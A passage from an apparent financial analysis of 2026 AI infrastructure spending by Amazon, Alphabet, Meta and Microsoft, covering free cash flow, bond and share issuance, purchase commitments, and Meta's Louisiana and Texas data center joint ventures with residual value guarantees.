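Amazon also depends a good deal on one customer, Anthropic. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036, however much it uses. If the backlog includes the full commitment, Anthropic accounts for almost a fifth of it. Anthropic has also promised other suppliers about $280 billion. If Anthropic had trouble paying, Amazon could lose cloud revenue while its investment in Anthropic fell in value.

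### The shares in July and October

Amazon's shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading on July 30, according to Gerut, even though the company had just reported its first negative trailing free cash flow of the year and raised its capex forecast by $20 billion. AWS had grown 37%, up from 28% in the previous quarter, and advertising revenue had grown 26%.

On October 29 the shares fell 5% at first and then 7% after hours, although AWS growth was even higher than before. The cash deficit was more than five times as large as in July, and Amazon said it would spend more. But the fall is weak evidence of how much investors disliked the spending itself, because total revenue, profit and Amazon's forecast of operating income for the holiday quarter were also below expectations. Advertising grew only 12%. Alphabet's shares had plunged earlier that day after it reported disappointing growth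 and heavier cash use, which probably contributed to Amazon's fall.

Part of the slowdown came from moving Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, from the third quarter in 2025 to the second quarter in 2026 in most large countries. Without that shift, total sales would have grown about 16% in the third quarter of 2026 instead of 12%. But if advertising and retail are in fact weakening, they will bring in less cash when Amazon needs it, while its new data centers still lack servers.

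## Alphabet: no buybacks and a record stock offering

Alphabet began 2026 with more spare cash than Amazon but raised more money from investors. In 2025, its operating cash flow was $25 billion higher than Amazon's, and it spent $40 billion less on property and equipment. It ended the year with $126.8 billion in reserves and $46.5 billion of long-term debt. In the first half of 2026, it raised about $106 billion in debt and equity, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly filing for June. Amazon raised $67 billion in the same period, all of it debt.

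In February, Alphabet forecast capex of $175 billion to $185 billion. It first raised that range by $5 billion. In July it raised the range again, to between $195 billion and $205 billion, above the $187.8 billion that analysts expected, and said capex would rise again in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). It spent $132 billion in the first nine months. To meet the plan, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

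Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the June quarter, which Fortune (2026) called a first in the company's history. The table splits Alphabet's half-year total into March and June quarters using the $5.9 billion June shortfall reported in The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026).

| Alphabet, $ billion | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
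|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 52.4 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Capex | 27.9 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |

Over the twelve months to September, free cash flow was still $19.7 billion, but only because those months included the last quarter of 2025. Operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If it grows as fast in the fourth quarter, fourth-quarter operating cash flow will be about $59 billion, and Alphabet will end the year with a free cash flow deficit of $9 billion to $19 billion. In February, analysts' forecasts implied a surplus of $10 billion to $20 billion. Most of the difference comes from the $20 billion Alphabet has since added to its spending plan. The rest comes from operating cash flow, which is on course to be about $9 billion below the analysts' forecast.

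### Bonds in six currencies

Alphabet was already borrowing heavily before the February warnings. In November 2025 it sold dollar and euro bonds for $24.8 billion after costs, according to James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*. Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)* reports that Alphabet sold another $20 billion of dollar bonds in February 2026 and that investors placed more than $100 billion of orders for them. It then borrowed in five other currencies.

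| Bonds sold in the first half of 2026 | Amount | Average interest rate | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 years |
| Sterling | £5.5 billion | 5.31% | 31 years |
| Swiss francs | CHF 3.1 billion | 1.06% | 10 years |
| Euros | €9.0 billion | 3.90% | 13 years |
| Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion | 4.35% | 15 years |
| Yen | ¥576.5 billion | 2.65% | 8 years |

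Some of the sterling bonds pay 6.125% a year and don't mature until 2126. By then, Alphabet will have replaced the servers it is buying now many times over.

Borrowing in several currencies gives Alphabet access to more lenders. It also offsets some exchange-rate risk. If the euro falls, Alphabet's European subsidiaries are worth less in dollars, but the dollar value of its euro debt falls too. Alphabet uses $23.8 billion of its foreign-currency debt to offset this risk.

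The bonds in the table cost about $2.1 billion a year in interest, or 4.2% of the roughly $51 billion borrowed. Alphabet can easily afford this, since its operating income was $80.5 billion in six months. In the June quarter, it earned slightly more interest on its reserves than it recorded as interest expense. Long-term debt was $98.2 billion at the end of June. Rijo reports another $28.7 billion of bond sales in the third quarter, which would raise the debt to about $127 billion before repayments.

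### No buybacks since December

Alphabet bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, although its board had authorized another $69.5 billion of purchases. It had spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025, so stopping them saved about half as much as it borrowed in the first half of 2026. It raised its quarterly dividend by 5%, to 22 cents a share, and paid $5.2 billion in dividends in the first half of 2026.

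### The parts of the June stock offering

In early June, Alphabet also began selling new shares. In *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, Dina (2026) called it the largest stock offering in history, ahead of one by the oil company Petrobras in 2010. Alphabet announced a total of $84.75 billion, but almost half of that was permission to sell shares later.

Alphabet sold 58 million common shares to the public at about $353 each. Half were voting Class A shares and half were nonvoting Class C shares. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought another 28 million shares in a private sale for $10.0 billion.

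Alphabet also sold preferred stock that will convert into Class A common shares around May 15, 2029. Each preferred share has a face value of $1,000 and pays a 6.25% dividend until then. Investors bought depositary shares, each representing a twentieth of a preferred share, for $50. If Class A shares trade at $355 or less at conversion, each preferred share converts into 2.816 of them. At $444 or more, it converts into 2.252, and between those prices it converts into $1,000 worth of shares. Holders bear the full loss if the stock falls below $355 and miss the first 25% of any gain above that price. In return, they collect the dividend, which costs Alphabet about $1.2 billion a year and can be paid in cash or shares. Alphabet spent $1.0 billion of the proceeds on options that could reduce the number of new shares if its stock rises.

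The remaining part is an at-the-market program, which lets Alphabet gradually sell up to $40 billion of shares at the market price. Alphabet had sold none by the end of June, but it sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, almost certainly through this program.

| $ billion, after costs | Full size | Received by end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Common shares sold to the public | 20.5 | 20.5 |
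| Common shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Convertible preferred stock | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| At-the-market program | up to 40.0 | 12.4 |
| Total | 89.5 | 61.9 |

The parts add up to about $5 billion more than the announced total, probably because the banks running the sale used an option to buy extra stock. Such options usually cover up to 15% of an offering. Excluding Berkshire's purchase and the later sales, the two public offerings made up $34.75 billion of the announced total. Adding 15% gives $40.0 billion, close to the $39.5 billion that Alphabet received after costs.

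Alphabet says it will use the at-the-market program mainly for taxes on employees' stock awards. When an award vests, the company holds back some of the shares and pays the employee's tax in cash. Alphabet spent $12.1 billion on payments related to stock awards in the first half of 2026. Selling shares to cover these payments frees the same amount of cash for data centers, so the stated purpose makes little practical difference. At the first-half rate, $40 billion would cover about 20 months of payments.

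### How much the new shares dilute the owners

An investor who owned 1% of Alphabet just before the June sale would have held 121.4 million of its roughly 12,144 million shares. Alphabet issued 86 million new common shares to the public and Berkshire, which raised the total to 12,230 million and reduced that stake to 0.993%. The preferred stock could add up to 54 million shares in 2029, and selling the full $40 billion through the at-the-market program would add about 113 million more at the June price. With both additions, the investor's stake would fall to 0.98%.

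The whole offering therefore dilutes existing owners by about 2%. To offset this, the money raised has to increase Alphabet's total profit by about 2.1%.

The end of buybacks also affected Alphabet's share count. In the first half of 2025, Alphabet bought back more shares than it issued to employees, and the count fell 0.9%. In the first half of 2026, it rose 1.2%. But the timing was good for long-term owners. Alphabet paid an average of about $174 a share for the stock it bought back in early 2025 and sold new stock a year later at twice that price.

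### Why sell shares with so much in reserve?

Alphabet's business generated $4.3 billion of free cash flow in the first half. The company spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mostly on the security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. It spent another $17.3 billion on dividends and payments related to stock awards. It added the remaining new money, about $35 billion, to its reserves.

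Those reserves stood at $242.5 billion in June, almost double the December figure. Cash flow and fundraising do not explain the other $80 billion or so of the increase, which is probably mostly Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX. That stake appears to have moved into marketable securities and risen in value. Alphabet could sell the stake, but it is a less dependable reserve than government bonds because its price can fall just when the company needs the money.

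New shares also looked cheaper than debt at first. In June, Alphabet raised $30.5 billion by selling common shares equal to 0.7% of the company. At the first-half rate, 0.7% of its operating income is about $1.1 billion a year. Borrowing the same amount at the 4.8% it paid on its dollar bonds would have cost about $1.5 billion a year. But bond interest is fixed, while the new shareholders' portion of income grows with the business. Once operating income rises by about another 30%, as much as it rose between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the shares will cost existing owners more per year than the bonds would have.

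Safety is a better reason to sell shares. Alphabet can cut the dividend on its shares without defaulting, and raising equity preserves its room to borrow later without endangering its credit rating. That room was already large, since in June Alphabet still had more cash and securities than debt, and S&P might downgrade it if net debt reached $200 billion. The share sale therefore makes the most sense as preparation for several more years of heavy spending. Alphabet had already signed contracts that made such spending likely.

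### What reduced cash flow in the third quarter

Free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to −$9.1 billion a year later, a drop of $33.5 billion. Capex more than doubled, from $24.0 billion to $51.4 billion, which accounts for $27.4 billion of the drop. The rest came from operating cash flow, which fell by $6.1 billion even though operating income rose 30%.

Rijo traces the weaker operating cash flow mainly to working capital, which includes inventory, unpaid customer bills, and the company's own unpaid expenses. Changes in working capital reduced operating cash flow by $17.4 billion in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier.

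One large payment was a European Commission fine over Google's contracts with makers of Android phones. The Commission imposed the fine in 2018, and Google paid $5.2 billion, including interest, after losing its final appeal in July 2026. Google had set aside about $12 billion more for other fines and settlements, so large legal payments could well reduce its free cash flow in another quarter.

Increases in inventory used $3.2 billion of cash in the quarter and $11.0 billion over nine months. Most of the inventory is probably for the complete systems Alphabet has begun selling, which are built around its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Alphabet records the cost of building these systems as inventory, which reduces operating cash flow, rather than as capex, as it does for servers in its own data centers. It gets the cash back when customers pay, but a growing chip business needs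 more parts and unfinished systems in stock, so inventory could keep using cash for as long as sales rise.

Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion, and without the inventory increase as well, about −$0.6 billion. These two items account for nearly all of the deficit, but even without them free cash flow would have been far below the $24.5 billion surplus of a year earlier. Higher capex accounts for most of that gap, and capex is due to rise by at least another $12 billion in the fourth quarter.

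Other causes are harder to classify. An increase in "other assets" used $7.8 billion of cash, more than either the fine or the inventory. If this was largely advance payments to suppliers, it is part of the building program and may continue. Customers' unpaid bills grew by $3.9 billion, which is expected when cloud sales are rising so fast.

Alphabet is also renting capacity from other companies because it cannot build its own quickly enough. In June it signed a short-term lease, due to start in the third quarter, that commits it to pay about $5.8 billion. S&P Global reported that management expected renting capacity to reduce profit margins that quarter. Capex does not include this rent, so it leaves out some of the cost of the AI buildout.

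Alphabet's earlier cash flow figures looked better because it had not yet paid for some of its property and equipment. At the end of June, it owed $29.1 billion for these purchases, up from $10.6 billion a year before. Some of the third quarter's capex probably paid for equipment that had arrived in the spring.

### Commitments of $924 billion

Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These are contracts to buy chips, servers, electricity and video rights. The total was up $113 billion from $811.0 billion in June, an increase of more than twice Alphabet's capex over the same three months.

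The commitments equal about five and a half years of operating cash flow at the 2025 rate. Alphabet expects its long-term supply contracts, the largest part, to run generally through 2030. If it paid the whole $924.4 billion at an even rate by the end of that year, it would pay about $218 billion a year, more than its capex plan for 2026. This is a rough guide, because some energy contracts last until 2054, some of the components will go into systems that Alphabet sells, and delivery dates can change. Still, Alphabet probably could not return to its 2025 level of spending for several years without breaking or renegotiating contracts.

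Contracts this long would make it expensive for Alphabet to stop buying servers within months, as Jassy said Amazon could. But they also secure scarce supplies, and Alphabet's customers had made commitments too, giving it a backlog of $567.7 billion in signed future revenue. Alphabet also needs much of the equipment for Search and YouTube, whose future revenue isn't in the backlog.

Rijo puts Alphabet's total commitments at $1.08 trillion, which leaves a little over $150 billion for leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Data center and energy leases not yet on the balance sheet make up $130.5 billion of that $150 billion, up from $85.2 billion of leases in June.

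Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centers and power equipment. If the tenant of one of these data centers stops paying, Alphabet has to cover the payments, but it can take over the lease and either use the building or rent it to someone else. That right is valuable as long as computing capacity is scarce. But tenants are most likely to default when demand for AI computing has fallen, and Alphabet would then have little use for the extra buildings.

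### The fall in the shares

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after its results, to close at $283.82. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) quotes intraday estimates that the company lost $480 billion to $511 billion in market value. That is more than 50 times the quarter's cash shortfall, so investors must also have lowered their expectations for later years.

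Alphabet's revenue of $127.6 billion was also about $0.6 billion below forecasts, and its earnings per share were $2.12 instead of the expected $3.02 (정, 2026, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*). Much of the gap in earnings came from a fall in the value of Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, which did not reduce its cash. Without those losses, earnings would have been $2.67 a share, still below the forecast.

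The Irish Times blamed the revenue miss on Search in its headline. Search revenue grew 12% and still provided half of Alphabet's total, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But paid clicks on Google's ads rose only 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, which implies growth of about 12% in the first half. Ads shown on partner websites fell 14%. Advertising brings in most of the cash that Alphabet spends on data centers, so a slowdown would matter even if the AI business did well.

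Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion. Some of this growth came from selling TPU systems, and revenue from selling equipment may be less regular than revenue from renting it out. Alphabet's total operating income rose 30%, with Cloud accounting for about four fifths of the increase. Part of the increase reflects a $3.5 billion European fine that had reduced the 2025 figure. Excluding that fine and a $1.0 billion charge for new European fines in 2026, Alphabet's operating income grew about 20%.

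There was so much news that day that nobody can say how much of the fall came from the cash deficit. The reaction to the July results is somewhat clearer. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% even though cloud revenue grew 82% and the company reported a record profit, most of it from paper gains. Fortune attributed the drop to the negative cash flow. Alphabet also raised its capex forecast that day, so investors were probably reacting to the spending as well as to the deficit it caused.

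The lower share price makes Alphabet's next stock sales more expensive for its existing shareholders. About $27.6 billion of the at-the-market program remained at the end of September. Raising that sum would take about 97 million shares at $283.82, compared with about 78 million at the June price. Each dollar raised at $283.82 gives new shareholders a claim on about 4.7 cents of yearly operating income, up from 3.7 cents in June. Selling shares has therefore lost nearly all of its initial cost advantage over issuing bonds at 4.8%.

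## Meta: leased data centers and guarantees that stay off the balance sheet

Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That deficit was much smaller than Amazon's or Alphabet's. Meta has arranged for outside investors to cover most of the cost of two large data center campuses, which would otherwise count as Meta's own capex.

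The table's figures for the March and June quarters come from the second-quarter results that Meta (2026) published in July. Operating cash flow for the September quarter comes from 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. The December column is the 2025 totals minus the first nine months.

| Meta, $ billion | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 36.2 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
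| Capex, including finance lease principal | 22.1 | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 14.1 | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Meta's free cash flow was still about $25 billion over the twelve months to September, but all of it came from the first two quarters in the table, and the last two together were slightly negative. Meta now expects 2026 capex of $135 billion to $145 billion, compared with the $115 billion to $135 billion it expected in January. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth quarter.

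Meta's operating cash flow grew 22% in the first nine months. If it grows as fast in the fourth quarter, Meta will end the year between a $6 billion surplus and a $4 billion deficit. If it grows 9%, as it did in the third quarter, Meta will end between a $1 billion surplus and a $9 billion deficit. In February, analysts' forecasts implied a result between a $15 billion surplus and a $5 billion deficit. Meta has since added $10 billion to $20 billion to its spending plan, but its business is also bringing in more cash than analysts expected.

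Some of that extra cash may not recur. Meta paid $2.0 billion in income taxes in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier, and that drop accounts for about a quarter of the growth in its operating cash flow. Its accounts payable also rose by $7.0 billion in those six months. Hardly any of the increase was for operating expenses, so most of it was probably for equipment and construction that Meta would pay for later in the year.

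### Advertising has to pay for the data centers

Unlike Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, Meta has no large cloud business. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, so Meta has to earn back the cost of its new data centers mainly through more effective ads and new products of its own. It therefore depends less than Amazon does on whether AI developers can pay their bills, but it has no large backlog of signed contracts to set against the cost.

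Meta showed 10% more ads in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Better AI can raise both numbers by keeping people on the apps longer and matching ads to them more accurately. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that online commerce was the largest source of the growth in advertising, and some of that may reflect bigger budgets at online stores rather than better AI.

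Meta's revenue rose by $13.4 billion from the third quarter of 2025, but higher costs took up most of the increase. Excluding a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement, costs rose by $11.0 billion, which left $2.3 billion of extra operating income in a quarter when capex rose by $15.5 billion. This comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because much of the equipment it bought in the quarter was not yet in use, and research on future products reduces current profit. Still, advertising growth on this scale does not yet pay for the expansion.

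New products are even further from earning enough to pay for it. In a passage Fitzgerald quotes, Meta told investors that Muse, its AI agent, is "very compute-intensive to run". Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once it brings in enough revenue. Meta may well achieve that efficiency, since the cost of running AI models has been falling quickly, but it also needs people or advertisers to pay for the product.

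### Bonds, buybacks and a new class of stock

Meta bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on them in the first half of 2025. It kept paying its dividend of about $1.35 billion a quarter. It also paid $8.7 billion in taxes on employees' stock awards, more than three times what it paid in dividends.

Meta raised $24.9 billion from bonds in the second quarter. Its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion in June. According to Longport's summary of the July earnings call, Meta said it was using more debt because this lowered its overall cost of funding, and that it favored long-dated bonds for long-lived investments such as AI infrastructure. Its cash and marketable securities rose from $81.2 billion in March (Meta, 2026) to $90.3 billion in June, still more than its long-term debt.

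Meta has also cut spending elsewhere. It laid off about 8,000 people in May and is moving money from Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division, to AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). It expects the division to lose about $15 billion in 2027, down from between $18 billion and $19 billion in 2026. The saving of $3 billion to $4 billion would cover about ten days of capex at the 2026 rate.

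In January 2027 Meta plans to create nonvoting Class C shares, which it could use for investment, acquisitions and employees' pay. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) says the aim is to raise cash while protecting the control of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. Selling the shares could raise a large sum without reducing his share of the votes. Alphabet has already sold nonvoting shares to the public, but Meta has announced no such sale.

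Meta may also need that money for legal costs. On October 21 a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a privacy case, about as much as Meta's free cash flow for the preceding twelve months. Meta plans to appeal and may have to post collateral during the appeal. Rijo calculates that interest of 15% a year would add $3.75 billion annually while the judgment stands. Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health could cost up to another $18.6 billion. Most of that is due in installments over ten years, so the third-quarter charge reduced profit long before Meta pays most of the cash.

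### The Louisiana venture, step by step

In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build and own a data center campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta, 2025). The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Each side pays its share of the roughly $27 billion cost of the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections. That cost does not include the servers.

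Meta gave the venture the land and the unfinished buildings. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta. Most of the remaining money is debt. Beignet Investor, a company set up for the deal, raised $27.3 billion, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). The lenders include the bond investor PIMCO.

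If Meta had built the campus alone, its free cash flow would have fallen by $27 billion over the construction period. Its 20% share is $5.4 billion. Fitzgerald could not tell whether Meta will count that share as capex or as an investment. If it is an investment, free cash flow will exclude it too. Meta also spent $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on assets held for sale, which its free cash flow excludes. The Louisiana land and buildings were in the same category before the transfer, so the money probably went to early construction on another campus that Meta intended to transfer to investors.

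Meta will start renting the campus in 2029. Its first leases last four years and commit it to about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. It can renew them to stay for 20 years in total, which would cost about $62 billion at the same rent.

Four years is a short lease for a building this expensive and specialized. If Meta left in 2033, the owners might not find another tenant willing to pay enough to cover the debt. Meta therefore gave them a residual value guarantee, a promise that if it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed threshold, it will pay the difference. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, and the threshold starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

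Suppose Meta leaves after the first four years, when the threshold has declined to $25 billion and the site is worth $18 billion:

payment = threshold − value of the site = $25 billion − $18 billion = $7 billion

Meta would owe nothing if the site were worth $25 billion or more, and the full $25 billion if it were worthless. If Meta owed $7 billion, it would have paid a total of $19.3 billion for four years' use, or $4.8 billion a year instead of $3.1 billion.

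The guarantee also makes leaving less attractive. Renewing for another four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion. If Meta left, it would avoid that rent but owe $7 billion, saving only $5.3 billion. It might reasonably keep a data center it barely needed, especially if it expected the site's value to recover before the next renewal.

### Why the renewals and the guarantee are not liabilities

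Under American accounting rules, a company records rent as a liability when the lease begins, and includes rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. The credit rating agency Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), puts that threshold at a probability of more than 70%.

Meta can honestly say it is less certain than that about renewing the lease. The technology inside a data center typically lasts four to six years, so renewing also means buying a new generation of equipment, which costs much more than the rent. Meta would make this decision in about 2033, and nobody knows how much computing it will need by then.

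A different test applies to the guarantee. Companies normally record a financial guarantee at its fair value when they give it, but the rules exempt a residual value guarantee that is part of a lease. Meta has to record an expected payout only if one is "probable". It would owe a payout only if it ended the lease and the site was then worth less than the threshold.

The two tests can let Meta leave out both the later rent and the guarantee, even though it must either stay and pay rent or leave and perhaps pay the guarantee. Suppose Meta sees a 60% chance of renewing. Renewal is not reasonably certain, so Meta leaves out the later rent. The chance of leaving is only 40%, so a payout under the guarantee isn't probable either, and Meta leaves that out too. In its accounts for 2025, Meta stated that payments under the guarantee were not probable and that it had recorded no liability for them.

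Moody's considers the treatment reasonable for now, because the guarantee is worth little before Meta moves in, and it does not accuse Meta of breaking the rules. But as the start of the leases approaches, Moody's may count its own estimate of the likely payments as debt when it assesses Meta's credit. David Gonzales, one of the report's two analysts, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction."

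Meta must include the venture and its debt in its own accounts if it both directs the decisions that matter most to the venture's results and bears a significant part of its gains or losses. Meta manages construction and the finished property, will rent the whole campus, and guarantees its value, but it owns only 20% of the venture. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted that the venture could stay out of Meta's accounts, but called the question "especially challenging" and listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for the most difficult judgments in an audit.

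S&P, Moody's largest competitor, was less concerned in October 2025. It left the guarantee out of Meta's debt because an independent appraisal put the site's value well above the threshold. S&P has since warned about debt-like commitments at hyperscalers more generally. Beignet had hired S&P to analyze the deal, which is some reason for caution. S&P's argument also relies on an appraisal made when data centers were scarce. Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI computing has collapsed, and the site would then probably be worth far less than the appraisal suggests.

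### What Meta gets for the guarantee

Meta defends the arrangement by saying it provides flexibility. The company can have a very large data center in 2029 without deciding now whether it will want one in 2045, and it says it gives the guarantee in exchange for that choice. This flexibility is valuable because an owner who no longer needs a data center has to find a buyer for all of it, while Meta can leave after four years and pay only the shortfall in the site's value, if there is one.

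Meta appears to be paying several hundred million dollars a year for the right to leave the campus and for keeping the debt off its balance sheet. Its rent averages $3.1 billion a year. A company that borrowed $27 billion at 5% and repaid it in equal installments over 20 years would pay about $2.2 billion a year and own the campus at the end. The comparison is rough because Meta will get some of the difference back through its 20% stake, and the rent may cover things a loan would not.

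Moody's adds that leasing can also reduce flexibility. A company can't sell a data center it doesn't own or use it as security for a loan, and it still has to pay the promised rent if the industry changes quickly. This objection is strongest for long leases. For the Louisiana data center, the cost of the guarantee matters more than the lost flexibility.

The other defense is that Meta's filings disclose the $12.3 billion commitment, the renewal options and the $28 billion threshold, so a careful investor can work out the most that Meta could owe. But the rules don't require Meta to update its estimate of what it expects to owe until a payment becomes probable. Moody's wants companies to report large changes in that estimate earlier, because a rising figure would warn investors that the site was losing value. Earlier reporting is a modest request, and would address most of the complaint without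 changing what counts as a liability.

### The Texas venture

In July 2026, Meta announced a similar venture with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, for a 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026).

| | Louisiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Majority owner (80%) | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Debt raised | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
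| Cash from majority owner at the start | about $7 billion | about $4.9 billion |
| Cash paid to Meta at the start | about $3 billion | about $1 billion |
| First lease | four years from 2029 | four years from 2028 |
| Longest possible use | 20 years | 20 years |
| Guarantee threshold at the start | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |

The ventures pay Meta at the start to reduce its share of the contributions. In Texas, Meta contributes land and unfinished buildings worth $2.3 billion, and BlackRock contributes $4.9 billion in cash. Without a payment, Meta would have put in almost a third of the total. The venture pays it $1 billion, which reduces its net contribution to $1.3 billion, close to a fifth.

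In both ventures, the guarantee threshold starts slightly above the debt, probably deliberately. If Meta stays, its rent pays the lenders, and if it leaves, the value of the site plus Meta's payment should be enough to repay them. The lenders therefore depend mainly on Meta's credit, even though Meta is not the borrower. Adding both ventures' debt to the $83.7 billion of long-term debt Meta had in June would raise the total by almost half, to about $123 billion.

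Meta could pay both guarantees in full without threatening its solvency. The two thresholds add up to about $41 billion at the start, less than half of the cash and securities it held in June, and it would owe that much only if both sites became worthless. The guarantees still matter because Meta could repeat the structure many times, and because the payments would fall due when its AI business was already doing badly.

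### The total for five companies, and Meta's $825 billion

Most of the leases that hyperscalers have signed are simpler than the one in Louisiana, but they also stay off the balance sheet until they begin. Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. The $662 billion equaled 113% of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it, though Moody's notes that this comparison overstates what the leases will eventually add to debt. The figure is a simple sum of payments over many years, while a balance sheet would discount later payments and show a smaller amount.

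By August 2026 the figure for the same five companies had reached $1.1 trillion, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis reported in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The bank also counted $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments by those five companies and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) calculated a larger total of about $3.2 trillion for the same seven companies, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. Its count includes the most the companies could owe under guarantees, which probably explains part of the difference. KBRA warns against treating the whole sum as debt, because a fixed rent, an order for chips and a guarantee that may never require payment are different obligations. It also found that six of the seven still had little debt and lease liability relative to their earnings, so its main concern is how much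 of their future cash they have committed.

Meta's commitments have grown even faster. Its leases that had not yet begun totaled $58.1 billion in September 2025, according to OpenCapital, and $182.9 billion in March 2026, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). By September they had reached $355.7 billion, six times the figure of a year earlier and well over twice Alphabet's. In July alone, Meta signed about $68 billion of data center leases that will run for 18 to 20 years, BTW Media reports.

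Those long leases are easier to assess than the Louisiana ones because the $355.7 billion total includes nearly all the rent Meta is likely to pay on them. For Louisiana, the total includes only the first four years of rent, or $12.3 billion. It leaves out the guarantee and up to 16 more years of rent on a campus that Meta may well keep.

Meta also had $454.5 billion of non-cancelable contracts for cloud capacity, servers, electricity and consumer devices, and it may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity if the supplier finds no other customer. These bring its future spending commitments to about $825 billion, up from about $700 billion in July, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Alphabet's purchase commitments are twice as large as Meta's, but Alphabet can pass some of the equipment and capacity on to cloud customers.

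Meta's contract payments due in 2027 also rose, from $47.7 billion as of March to $121.4 billion as of September, which is more than its operating cash flow in 2025. All of these payments will reduce free cash flow, whether or not they count as capex. Some contracts also tie up cash in advance. Meta had to set aside $5.0 billion in March under a purchase agreement, and its restricted cash grew from $3.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.8 billion in June. The $90.3 billion of reserves does not include this restricted cash.

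Axios notes that companies could try to renegotiate commitments like these, and suppliers might agree if other buyers are waiting. Investors still reacted to the new total. Meta's shares rose more than 5% after it reported its results on the evening of October 21, even though free cash flow had turned negative. The next day, after the filing revealed the $825 billion in commitments, they fell by as much as 7.1%, according to 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*. The negative free cash flow and the higher capex forecast were already public, so the commitments more likely caused the fall.

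The bond market moved in the same direction, as the price of insuring Meta's debt against default for five years rose to a record 119.3 basis points. At that price, covering $100 million of debt cost about $1.2 million a year. If lenders recovered 40% of their money in a default, a common assumption, the price would imply roughly a 2% chance of default each year. The actual chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing the risk. The price is still surprisingly high for a company that had more cash and securities than long-term debt in June.

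## Microsoft: free cash flow that is still positive

Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to September 2026, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports operating cash flow of $58.0 billion, up 29% from a year earlier. But cash capital spending doubled from $19.4 billion to $39.4 billion, so free cash flow fell 28%.

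The March figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*, except for total capex, which comes from The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026).

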